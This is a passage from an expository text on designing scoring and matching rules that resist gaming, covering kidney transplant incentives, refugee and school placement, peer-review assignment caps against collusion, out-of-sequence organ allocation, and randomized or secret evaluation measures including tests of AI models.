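CMS chose a sum for the hospitals at the other end of the process. Its Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model, which began on 1 July 2025 and is due to run for six years, is mandatory for certain hospitals that transplant kidneys. It pays a bonus or charges a penalty according to a score out of 100. When the model began, the points came from three measures:

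| Measure | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Number of kidney transplants, compared with a target | 60 |
| Acceptance of organ offers, compared with what one would expect for similar offers | 20 |
| Share of transplanted kidneys that keep working | 20 |

A hospital that scores more than 60 points receives a bonus for each transplant covered by the model. The bonus rises linearly from $0 at 60 points to $15,000 at 100, so a score of 70 earns $3,750 per transplant. Scores from 41 to 59 bring neither a bonus nor a penalty, and lower scores bring a penalty of up to $2,000.

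Because the score is a sum, a hospital can trade one measure against another. Suppose it accepts riskier kidneys, gains ten points for volume and loses five because more of the kidneys fail. If its score was already above 60, it earns another $1,875 per transplant. A minimum score for kidney survival could block that trade, but CMS may well want hospitals to make it, since many patients are better off with an imperfect kidney than with years of dialysis. A sum is reasonable when the designer accepts the trade-offs that the weights imply, but it would be a bad choice if one of the measures covered something a hospital must never sacrifice.

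Here too, one action can raise two scores. A hospital that accepts more of the kidneys it is offered improves both its acceptance figure and its volume. This overlap is harmless because more patients receive kidneys. It would be worse if a hospital arranged not to receive offers it would refuse, since that might improve its acceptance figure without any extra transplants. The maximum weight of volume is three times that of acceptance, which limits how much this tactic can raise the hospital's total score.

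A hospital can improve its kidney survival rate by turning away sicker patients, unless the measure takes their condition into account. CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model* (2026) revised the model from its second year, which began on 1 July 2026. According to the American Hospital Association's summary, *CMS finalizes changes to Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model* (2026), CMS adopted a new risk adjustment for this measure, in line with the one the national transplant registry uses. A better adjustment gives hospitals less reason to avoid difficult cases, although they can still benefit from avoiding patients whose risks the data don't record.

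The same revision raised the minimum size for inclusion from 11 to 15 transplants in each baseline year, which removes some hospitals whose results would depend heavily on chance. CMS also required hospitals to tell patients when their waiting-list status changes. After objections from the association and others, it dropped a proposal to notify patients about organ offers their hospital had declined. Those notices would have let patients see when a hospital refused kidneys they might have wanted.

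The model's first year ended in June 2026, so it is too early to know whether hospitals have found easy ways to earn points. An increase in transplants wouldn't be enough to tell, because organ procurement organisations are also under pressure to supply more kidneys. A fairer test would compare hospitals in the model with similar ones outside it, and follow their patients for long enough to see whether the extra kidneys keep working.

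## Limiting what the matcher may optimise

A measure can fail even when nobody games it, because the matcher may rely on it too heavily. Suppose a program predicts the benefit of every possible pairing and picks the assignment with the highest total. Like the school that admitted the top exam marks, it also selects for predictions that are too high by chance, and it finds more of these as it searches more pairings. A designer can limit this by making the matcher stop short of the maximum.

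### Why the highest score can be a bad choice

Suppose the proxy for a pairing's value is the sum of its true value and a measurement error, which are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the formula used earlier for exam marks, a pairing with a proxy of 4 has an expected true value of 2.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that value and error are independent. If the goal *G* has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, then for normal distributions with mean 0

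$$E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the same ratio approximately holds for the average of all cases above a high threshold *m*, provided that the goal varies more than the error. Selecting harder on the proxy then keeps raising the goal, but the proxy gets worse at ranking the cases that remain. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In the example with independent errors, the correlation between proxy and value falls from 0.71 over all pairings to about 0.27 among those with a proxy above 4. The matcher can still use high scores to select pairings, but it should give little weight to the order at the very top.

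The proviso matters if people with weak cases exaggerate most. Suppose the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5. The ratio is then −0.25, so a case with a proxy score of 4 has an expected goal value of −1. The cases with the highest proxy scores are therefore expected to be worse than average, even though the goal and the error are both normally distributed.

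High scores can also be misleading when errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Even rare large errors can be enough. For example, suppose that in one case in a hundred the error is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 10.

| Proxy | Expected value, normal errors only | Expected value, one wild error in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
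| 3 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.01 |

Up to a proxy score of about 4, the expected value rises with the score. A score of 7 almost certainly contains a very large error, so the expected value is back near the average of the whole pool.

The goal's expected value can fall further if large errors go with low values. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is never negative and averages 1, but its expected value approaches 0 as the matcher selects more strictly, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. Under one setting of their model, doubling a high threshold cuts the goal's expected value to a quarter. The goal falls faster in their example when the error has a lighter tail, because a given extreme error then goes with an even lower value.

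A designer rarely knows the shape of the tail, but can check how past cases with the highest scores turned out. If outcomes stop improving above some score, the designer has no reason to make the matcher prefer higher scores.

### A floor instead of a maximum

Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, propose a rule that meets a minimum average outcome and otherwise follows people's preferences. They developed it for refugee resettlement, where agencies in Switzerland and the United States had already tried assigning families to the places where a model predicted the most employment.

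Their *constrained priority mechanism* is random serial dictatorship with a floor on the average predicted outcome. Each family in turn gets the highest location on its list that has room and still lets the program place everyone else without the average falling below the floor. If no location on its list qualifies, the family waits until the end, when the program places all such families wherever they raise the predicted outcome most.

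One of their examples has two families and three locations with one place each. Family 1 ranks the locations A, B, C, and its predicted chances of employment are 10% at A, 50% at B and 90% at C. Family 2 ranks them A, C, B, and its predicted chances are 10% at A, 50% at C and 90% at B. Family 1 goes first.

| Rule | Family 1 | Family 2 | Average predicted employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | A (first choice) | C (second choice) | 30% |
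| Floor of 45% | A (first choice) | B (third choice) | 50% |
| Maximum | C (third choice) | B (third choice) | 90% |

The rule with the floor is strategy-proof because a family's list affects neither its turn nor which locations are open to it. The random order matters a lot, though. Giving both families their second choice would also average 50%, but the rule can't produce that result, whichever family goes first. A floor on the average also lets one family do very badly, as family 1 does with a 10% chance of work.

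Adding a floor to top trading cycles is harder. In another of their examples, the swap a person wants most would violate the floor, so trading stops and she keeps her provisional place. If she lies and asks for her second choice instead, the floor allows the swap, and she gets a place she prefers to her provisional one.

Acharya and colleagues tested their rule on 561 refugee families who arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016, and on 1,000 kindergarten pupils at 33 schools in Tennessee. Nobody had recorded these people's preferences, so the researchers inferred them from which refugees moved away and which pupils changed school. They assumed everybody listed ten places.

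| | Refugees employed | Refugees in a top-three location | Average test score | Pupils in a top-three school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual placements | 34% | – | 1,490 | – |
| Low floor, so preferences decide | 41% | 25% | 1,502 | 42% |
| Highest possible floor | 52% | 15% | 1,519 | 10% |

The second and third rows are predictions. Even the low floor seems to beat the actual placements, but part of the gain for refugees comes from the short lists. When a family gets none of its ten choices, the program places it by predicted employment. With complete lists, following preferences gives only 36%. Short lists also weaken the guarantee that families can safely report their true preferences, because the proof assumes that they actually don't care which unlisted location they get.

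Each time the floor for refugees rises, the number who get one of their top three choices falls by more than it did the time before, so a floor a little below the maximum avoids the worst of the loss. The trade-off is harsher for the schools because nearly everyone wants the same few. If refugee families knew where they were likely to find work, their lists might agree more with the predictions, and fewer families would then lose their top choices at a given floor.

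The 52% is also subject to the selection on error described above, because the program chose the placements that its own predictions favoured. Suppose 40 locations were equally good for a family and each prediction had an independent normal error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The location with the highest prediction would then appear about 11 points better than average by chance alone. Real locations differ and have limited room, so the bias is probably smaller, but the actual employment rate would probably fall short of 52%.

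The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. The refugee model predicts employment 90 days after arrival, because the US programme aims for refugees to support themselves quickly. A city with many low-paid vacancies may score better on that measure than one where a nurse can learn English and requalify. If early jobs are a poor guide to later earnings, a high floor keeps families from the locations they want without making them better off in the long run. A family may also know which city suits its plans, and overriding its list with predictions discards that knowledge. The designer could compare how refugees are doing in the two kinds of city after several years before raising the floor.

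Changing the order in which families are served is an easier way to improve the match. Acharya and colleagues suggest starting with the families whose predicted outcome is much the same everywhere, since their choices hardly affect the floor. This is still strategy-proof and recovered much of the possible gain in a test on 100 families, but it may systematically put people from some backgrounds last. With 100 families or fewer, the matcher could instead try many orders and keep the one that gives the most people a top-three location, but families could then gain by lying.

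### Limits on the mix of people

A matcher that selects only for high scores may also admit almost nobody from a disadvantaged group. Authorities usually respond by reserving places for the group (a quota) or adding a fixed bonus to its members' scores. *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms* (Çelebi and Flynn, 2024) proposes a bonus that shrinks as a school admits more members of the group.

Suppose 1,000 students apply for 500 places. The 400 from a disadvantaged group have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other 600 all score 70 in some years and 90 in others, perhaps because the exam suits them better in some years. The school values the first student it admits from the disadvantaged group as if they had 70 extra points, and this extra value falls by a quarter of a point with each further student from the group. The right bonus after *y* such admissions is therefore 70 − 0.25*y*.

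| Rule | Group members admitted when others score 70 | Group members admitted when others score 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Fixed bonus of 25 points | 220 | 140 |
| Shrinking bonus | 200 | 160 |

The quota ignores how well the group did that year, and the fixed bonus responds too strongly. In this example, both do worse than the shrinking bonus by the equivalent of 100 score points a year, though that is only a fifth of a point per place. Çelebi and Flynn prove that a fixed bonus is best in every circumstance only if the authority values each extra member of the group equally, and a quota only if the authority is extremely averse to falling short of its target. The shrinking bonus needs no forecast of the year's scores, so the school can publish it in advance as a table. If all schools use such bonuses, students can safely rank the schools honestly under deferred acceptance.

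Çelebi and Flynn estimate that Chicago's selective schools could eliminate 37.5% of the loss from failing to admit a diverse class. That reduction is 2.3 times the gain from enlarging the quotas in 2012. They had to use the district's choice of quotas to infer how much it values diversity, so the estimate depends on that inference being accurate.

None of these rules helps if people can fake membership of the group. Chicago classifies students partly by the census tract they live in, so a student who uses someone else's address could improve their chance of a place. Under the shrinking bonus, each impostor admitted also reduces the bonus for real members by a quarter of a point.

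### A lottery among those who clear a bar

The matcher can also treat all applicants who score above a threshold as equal and choose among them by lottery. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 20 places, with the values and errors from the first example. The table shows the average true value of the people chosen.

| Rule | Normal errors only | One wild error in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 highest proxies | 2.24 | 0.27 |
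| Lottery among proxies above 3 | 1.75 | 1.48 |
| Lottery among proxies above 2 | 1.32 | 1.26 |

If all errors are normally distributed, a lottery among proxies above 3 loses 22% of the value of picking the highest ones. If one error in a hundred is wild, nearly all of the 20 highest proxies contain a wild error, and the lottery does more than five times as well as picking them. A designer who has good reason to trust the extreme scores should pick from the top. Otherwise, the lottery protects against wild errors for a fairly small loss of value.

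The lottery works because a large error in a score gives no further advantage once the score clears the bar. If bad records make up a share *p* of all applicants, and the lottery draws from the top share *q*, then on average bad records can take at most *p*/*q* of the places, however high they score. With a bar at 3, about 2% of applicants qualify and the limit is roughly half the places, while the actual share in the example is 17%. With a bar at 2, about 8% qualify, the limit is 12%, and the actual share is 5%.

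The same reasoning applies to people who deliberately inflate their scores. With a bar at 3, about 200 people share 20 places, so cheating gives someone just below the bar a 10% chance of a place rather than a certain one. If a place is worth €3,000 to her, she has no reason to spend more than €300 on a false score. Above the bar, a higher score gains nothing. The chance of a place still jumps at the bar, which the ramp described earlier avoids. If many people inflate their scores to clear the bar, they also reduce the chances of those whose true scores clear it.

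### A cap on any one pairing

Large computer-science conferences use programs to assign thousands of papers to reviewers. The programs rely on *bids*, in which reviewers say which papers they want to review, and on the similarity between a paper's text and each reviewer's past publications. Two researchers who want to praise each other's work can bid for each other's papers and show little interest in the rest. A reviewer can also bid for a rival's paper to reject it.

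A matcher that ignores bids can still be gamed. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) shows that an author and a reviewer can work together to manipulate the text similarity. The author rewords the abstract to resemble the reviewer's work, and the reviewer chooses which of their own past papers the system compares it with.

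Jecmen and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, limit what such tricks can achieve. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity score of reviewer *i* and paper *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ the probability that the program pairs them. The program chooses the probabilities to

$$\text{maximise}\quad\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}x_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_{ij}\le Q,$$

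while giving every paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers. It then draws one complete assignment at random in a way that respects all of these probabilities. With *Q* = 0.5, a reviewer has at most an even chance of getting a particular paper, whatever she bids and however closely the text matches.

Suppose a paper needs three reviews, and the six best reviewers have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The usual rule picks the top three, for a total of 2.6. If each reviewer's chance of selection is capped at 0.5, the capped rule picks each of the six half the time, for an average total of 2.4, or 92% of the maximum. If a colluder fakes a score of 1, the usual rule always selects her, while the capped rule selects her half the time.

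In tests on data from past conferences, Jecmen and colleagues kept over 90% of the maximum total similarity with a cap of 0.5. The real loss may be smaller, since some of the highest similarity scores are errors or fakes. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) used the random draws at two venues to estimate review quality under other assignments, and found that randomisation reduced quality only slightly. The study measured quality by reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence, which may miss other differences.

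A tighter cap requires more suitable reviewers for each paper. With three reviews per paper, a cap of 0.5 requires at least six suitable reviewers and a cap of 0.1 requires at least thirty, which a small field may not have.

The cap also applies to each reviewer-paper pair separately, so a larger ring can get round it. Six colluders, each with a 50% chance of being assigned a friend's paper, could expect to fill all three reviewer places. Jecmen and colleagues show that limiting the chance that arbitrary pairs of reviewers are assigned to the same paper is NP-hard, though some practical restrictions, such as one reviewer per institution, are manageable. Colluders can also try repeatedly, and a reviewer and author with a 50% chance of being matched at each conference have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts.

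Conferences might not need a cap if they could reliably identify colluders from their bids. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested existing fraud-detection programs on two realistic sets of bids with simulated rings planted in them. In one set, colluders who escaped detection were assigned up to 30% of the papers written by other members of their ring. When ten colluders all bid for one another's papers, no program's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by more than 31%. Better detection may be possible with other data, but these results favour a defence that works without knowing who is colluding.

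### How exceptions defeat a limit

All of these limits fail if the matcher can ignore them at will. The formal rules for US kidney allocation set a strict limit. For each donated kidney, a program ranks the eligible patients, mainly by waiting time, and the organ procurement organisation offers it to them in that order. But if the organisation fears that nobody will accept the kidney in time, it can depart from the list and offer the kidney to a hospital it thinks will take it. That hospital can then give it to any of its patients.

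According to *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*, organisations placed 340 kidneys out of sequence in 2020 (2.3% of transplants from deceased donors) and 2,931 in 2023 (15.8%). By then, 91% of organisations used the exception. About 41% of the kidneys placed through it were in the better half by the standard quality index, so organisations were not using it only to save poor-quality kidneys from being discarded.

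Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, count 328 such transplants in 2020, 3,489 in 2023 and 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6% of the total. They also searched free-text notes for exceptions, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those cited earlier.

Organisations also stopped following the list much sooner in 2024 than in 2020, at a median position of 29 rather than 466. The first 29 patients can all be at a few hospitals, so those hospitals' refusals are weak evidence that a kidney is hard to place.

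To separate donor quality from the organisation's decision, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors whose two kidneys took different routes. One kidney went to a patient on the list, at a median position of 9, and the other went out of sequence. Even for these second kidneys, the median position at which the switch happened fell from 393 to 28.

| | Kidney placed on the list | Kidney placed out of sequence |
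|---|---|---|
| Median hours on ice | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipients transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Patient and kidney survival didn't differ significantly. If speed had been the aim, the hospital that took the first kidney would have been an obvious place to offer the second, but only 14.8% of second kidneys went there in 2024.

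The comparison isn't perfect, because the data don't record damage that affects only one kidney. Of the kidneys placed out of sequence, 58% were right kidneys, which surgeons often find harder to transplant because their vein is shorter. A hospital may also not want to take the risk of a doubtful donor twice. But these reasons existed in 2020 too, so they don't easily explain why organisations now leave the list so early.

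#### Whether the exceptions saved kidneys

*Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* finds that the exception has no appreciable effect on the share of kidneys used, even though the case for it is that it saves kidneys that would otherwise go to waste. The unused share reached a record 27.9% in 2023, according to *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*. AOPO's *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025) reports 9,266 unused kidneys in 2024 and an 83% increase in non-use over five years.

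The rise in waste doesn't prove that the exception failed, because organisations were also recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors, and more might have gone unused without it. The study by Yu and colleagues can't settle this either, since it included only transplanted kidneys. *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for livers. Out-of-sequence allocation rose from 5% to 18%, but organisations that used it more did not get more organs per donor. This is only a correlation, but if the exception saved many organs, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

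#### Whether the metrics caused the rise

The most obvious possible cause of the rise is pressure from CMS's two certification rates, neither of which penalises skipping patients. In *Designing a Better Allocation System for ‘Out of Sequence’ Deceased Donor Organs* (Glasgow, 2025), Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher on a federal task force about the practice, links the rise to this pressure, to a system that now sends kidneys further, and to the fear that they will go unused.

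The timing makes these causes hard to separate. CMS published its metrics in December 2020, and in 2021 a new allocation rule replaced local areas with circles of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that people have blamed both changes. Wood's *Why Has The Kidney Nonuse Rate Sharply Increased Since 2021?* emphasises the wider circles when explaining the rise in waste, because they mean more offers and more complicated transport. It also considers that the metrics push organisations towards more difficult donors.

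Neither change explains how the rise began. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* dates the start to 2019, when about one in 45 recently transplanted organs of all types had been allocated out of sequence. It lists other possible causes, including more kidneys from difficult donors and hospitals refusing organs they had said they would accept. The metrics may still have made an existing practice grow faster.

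Yu says in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026) that it is hard to tell from the data what drives the decisions, and that regular relationships between particular organisations and hospitals may play a part. One test would be whether organisations close to a certification cut-off increased their use of the exception more than those safely above it, as they should have if the metrics are the main cause. The practice had spread to all 56 organisations by 2024, which suggests that the threat of losing certification is not the whole explanation, though even the best performers have to keep up with rising cut-offs.

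#### An exception that leaves the limit standing

An exception needs to depend on a condition that the matcher can't bring about at will. There was no agreed way to count exceptions until June 2025, when OPTN/SRTR, the national transplant network and its registry, finalised an analytic definition. Some organisations record exceptions under nonstandard codes, so a simple count misses them.

A proposed rule for faster placement would have depended on how long a kidney had been on ice. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records the objection that the current system can't establish this time for the first out-of-sequence offer, so nobody could audit the rule. Position on the list is easier to record, but the committee's chair noted that organisations often send 100 or more offers at once. An organisation could therefore pass a threshold of 100 with its first batch, before any hospital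 had seriously considered the kidney.

A combined trigger would be harder to game. For example, an organisation could leave the list only after a set number of hospitals had each been given a fixed time to answer, with the system recording offers and replies automatically. It would then have to offer a second kidney to the hospital that took the first, and after that follow a shorter ranked list of hospitals with a record of accepting similar kidneys. This would stop the organisation from choosing the recipient, even in an emergency.

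The designer could also limit the number of exceptions. A limit of 5% of transplants would have allowed about 1,000 exceptions nationally in 2024, when there were 4,595. A strict limit could waste a kidney once an organisation had used up its allowance, so it would be safer to allow further exceptions but require a review of each.

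## Keeping the measure secret, random or changing

A cap on pairings limits how much people can gain from a false score, but they still know which score to inflate. A designer can also make that score harder to identify.

| Device | What participants no longer know | Why they change what they do |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the weights | How much each item counts | They can't tell which item is safe to neglect or worth faking |
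| Draw the items at random | Which of the possible items will count | Work on one item may bring nothing if the draw picks another |
| Replace the measure after a time | How long the current measure will last | A trick has to pay for itself before the change |

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes random choices that people see before they respond from those they don't. The difference matters because a school that hears in September that this year's inspection will cover only reading can neglect everything else, even though the choice was random.

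Keeping a measure's weights secret works only if people understand the goal. Manheim points out that they will then work on whatever they expect the designer to value. If they don't understand the goal, the rewards look arbitrary and motivate nobody.

### When uncertainty makes people balance their effort

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when this is true. In its model, a participant does two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If *e* is effort on the easier task and *h* is effort on the harder one, the participant's cost is ½(*e* + λ*h*)², with λ greater than 1.

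An employer who knew which task a participant found harder could pay λ times as much for it. One who doesn't know could offer two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, but participants would pick the scheme that pays more for the task they find easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear schemes gets both types of participant to work on both tasks.

Their alternative is a coin toss after the work is done. The employer pays β per unit for the task that wins the toss and *k*β for the other, where *k* is between −1 and 1. A participant who works on both tasks then chooses efforts that satisfy

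$$e+\lambda h=\frac{\beta(1+k)}{1+\lambda},\qquad \exp\!\big[r\beta(1-k)(e-h)\big]=\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda},$$

where *r* measures aversion to risk.

Suppose a school finds grammar easier to teach than essay writing (λ = 1.25). The authority tests only one of the two, chosen by coin toss, and pays 9 per unit of effort on it (β = 9, *k* = 0).

| Aversion to risk (*r*) | Effort on grammar | Effort on essays | Cost of the toss to the school |
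|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.16 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.67 | 0.06 |

The last column gives the certain loss that the school would dislike as much as the risk from the toss.

A risk-neutral school still teaches only grammar under the coin toss, because either subject pays 4.5 per unit on average and essays take more effort. A risk-averse school teaches both subjects to protect itself in case the toss goes against grammar. The most cautious school in the table bears little risk because its pay hardly depends on the toss.

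The two possible rates also have to differ enough. If the lower rate were at least 80% of the higher one (*k* ≥ 1/λ), no school would teach essays, however cautious it was.

A published scheme is better if the employer knows which task is harder, if the participant finds both equally hard, or if the participant isn't cautious enough to work on both. It is also better if the employer's desire for balance is weaker than the participant's preference for one task. When balance matters enough, the toss wins in three limiting cases:

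- The participant only slightly prefers one task.
- The participant is very averse to risk and the measurements are accurate.
- The errors in the two measurements are very small or nearly always coincide, so that counting both tasks would do little to average out luck.

These results come from a model, not an experiment. They suggest that a regulator should first ask how much an organisation fears a bad draw. An organisation that could lose its certification has more to fear than one whose budget might change by 1%.

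Randomness also discourages faking by lowering the average gain, which works even on people who aren't averse to risk. The family in the earlier example gained €2,100 on average from a false address, at an expected cost of €250. If distance counted in only half of all years, chosen by a draw after the deadline, the average gain would fall to €1,050, still more than the expected cost. To make the lie unprofitable, distance would have to count less than 12% of the time, and it would then have little effect on who got a place.

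### Random tests of AI models

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies random selection in the evaluation of AI models. Its results don't transfer directly to allocating school places or organs, partly because developers in the paper's model raise scores only by making real improvements.

An evaluator wants a model to do well on every task that matters to society, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know others, but doesn't know which tasks the evaluator knows. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator runs the test. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of test tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything outside it.

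Suppose the evaluator instead draws a single task from a private list. The developer's best response is to maximise average performance over the tasks it thinks the evaluator might draw. Truong and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss to society}\le 4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi).$$

Here *B* is the largest difference that any task can show between two models. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of weight that would have to move to make the developer's beliefs (π̃) match the tasks' real importance (μ). If they match exactly, the loss is zero. If 10% of the weight is in the wrong place and scores run from 0 to 1, the bound only limits the loss to 0.4. Beyond 25%, the bound is uninformative because the loss can't exceed *B* anyway.

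The evaluator can randomly select only tasks it knows about. A developer prepares for other tasks only if it overestimates what the evaluator knows, and it can stop once it learns of its mistake. If neither side knows about a task, random selection gives the developer no incentive to work on it.

Repeated tests give the developer a chance to learn. A score from one task is also very noisy, so the evaluator will want to draw several. Drawing *k* tasks cuts the variance to roughly 1/*k* of what it was, but it also reveals more of the list. After *t* rounds, if there are *N* tasks in all and the developer's beliefs were right at the start, the bound on the loss is

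$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N}.$$

With 400 tasks, the bound after ten rounds is about 0.1*B* for one task per round and 0.8*B* for ten.

Fresh questions of the same kind don't prevent this, because the developer is learning which kinds of task the evaluator uses. The evaluator has to find the kinds of task the test is missing, for example from users' reports of failures, and shift the test towards them. Truong and colleagues prove that the bound then falls over time, to a level that depends on how well the evaluator finds and fills the gaps. This may be slow in practice. They note that HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

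They tested the theory on partly simulated data. They took the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and used them to estimate eight underlying skills. They then simulated an evaluator whose tasks covered only four of the skills, and developers with a fixed capacity to divide among all eight. When tasks were selected at random, developers who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result. With a published list of tasks, they fell short of it however long the list was.

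Over 200 simulated rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its list, and it grew faster with more tasks per round. When the evaluator corrected 10% or 20% of the distribution each round, the loss rose and then fell. The loss stayed below 0.01 throughout, compared with a benefit to society of about 0.25 to 0.55 in the one-round test, so leakage did little harm in this simulation.

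The simulation also favors breadth, since a model can have 1 unit of one skill or about 0.71 units of each of two, which is more in total. In Ederer and colleagues' model, splitting effort has no such advantage, which is why the risk-neutral school ignored essays. No real developer changed its training in response to the random tests, so the evidence that developers would respond this way is still theoretical.

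### The case against secrecy

Secrets leak, and people with the right contacts usually hear them first. Even without a leak, outsiders can learn a lot from past decisions. In Germany, a campaign collected credit records from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that decisions can be worse when people know only part of the rule than when it is fully disclosed. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a natural score of at least 50, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 10 points. If the bank publishes a threshold of 60, everyone it wants to lend to can reach it and no one else can, as with the raised cut-off for certificates.

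Now suppose the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants guess 58. Those between 50 and 58 raise their scores to 58, while those between 58 and 60 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The bank refuses both groups, so an error of two points shuts out every qualified applicant between 50 and 60. If applicants guess 62 instead, only those between 50 and 52 lose out, because they wrongly think the threshold is beyond their reach.

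Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error from secrecy the *price of opacity*. They estimated it by simulating applicants' responses on data from 20,222 applications to Prosper, an online lending platform. When applicants could learn from only a few past decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 past decisions, it still added about 4 points. Of the qualified applicants who had little information and would have been approved under an open rule, roughly half were refused.

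Poorly connected applicants suffered most because they had fewer past decisions to learn from. One qualified applicant in the simulation knew mostly people the lender had refused. She changed her application based on what she inferred from their results, and lost a loan she would otherwise have got. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which people may see only the decisions about others like themselves, so unequal information between groups leads to unfair outcomes.

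These losses depend on the bank wrongly assuming that applicants know its rule. A bank that could predict their guesses could allow for them, and hiding the rule can even reduce errors. In the Kenyan phone experiment, which observed real people, the hidden formulas made smaller errors than the disclosed ones. But participants had only a week to respond to each challenge, so the experiment is weak evidence about a secret that has to last for years. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes if people respond to an average of past rules.

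A refused applicant who can't see the rule also can't show that the bank misapplied it, and doesn't know which real improvement would help next time. Outsiders can't check the rule for bias either. An authority that must justify its decisions in public should therefore have strong evidence of gaming before it hides the weights.

### A lottery over a published list

A test can be random without being secret. In Education Next's *Why Not Have Open Tests?*, Eric Hanushek of the Hoover Institution proposes a public bank of about 1,500 questions covering all of fourth-grade mathematics, from basic to advanced. Each pupil would answer a random selection on a computer. Teachers could teach to the test because it would cover everything they should teach. Hanushek compares this to the US knowledge test for private pilots, where he argues that learning the concepts is easier than memorising the answers.

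Suppose each test draws 40 questions at random from a public bank of 1,500. Someone who memorises 150 of the answers can expect to see only four of them on the test, whereas someone who obtains a fixed secret test needs only 40 answers for a perfect score. Because the bank is already public, it can't be leaked, and anyone can point out a bad question.

Hanushek would also have the computer choose harder or easier questions based on a pupil's earlier answers. This measures ability with fewer questions, but it makes memorising more useful. If only 300 questions are hard, a strong pupil who memorises 150 of them knows half the questions the computer is likely to ask.

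An open lottery works less well the more its list leaves out. If the bank leaves out geometry, every teacher can see that geometry doesn't count, which is the problem Truong and colleagues found with published tests. A designer who can list nearly everything that matters should publish the list and draw from it. Keeping the list private makes more sense when the designer knows it has large gaps but participants may not know where the gaps are.

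### Replacing a measure

Replacing a measure works well when honest preparation still helps under the new measure but old tricks don't. For example, students who learned the subject can still do well on a new exam each year, even though memorising last year's answers no longer helps. Manheim adds that students who know the usual types of question still have an unfair advantage.

The designer should fix review dates before the measure comes into use, and agree on signs that would trigger an earlier review:

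- Scores rise, but a separate check on the goal shows no improvement.
- Cases bunch just inside a cut-off.
- Random audits find more false claims than before.
- Something nearby gets worse. In Manheim's example, a sales target leads to pushy selling, which shows up as fewer repeat customers.

The people who run the system shouldn't decide alone whether to replace the measure, because its results may affect their careers and participants may persuade them to reveal the next measure. Manheim recommends that someone who isn't directly involved make any choices that come after the fact. That person's discretion should also have limits. For example, the authority could publish three acceptable measures in advance and choose among them by public draw. It could also try a new measure in randomly chosen districts first, since an unfamiliar source of data may fail in unexpected ways.

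When a measure changes, people who worked honestly to meet the old one need separate treatment. Suppose a housing office gives priority to tenants who complete a one-year maintenance course, then finds that many certificates are forged and announces that the course will stop counting. Tenants who took the course did what the office asked. The office could let anyone who enrolled before the announcement use the course in one more application, after confirming attendance with the college. The cutoff should be the date of the announcement, not of the change itself, or people will rush to enrol in between.

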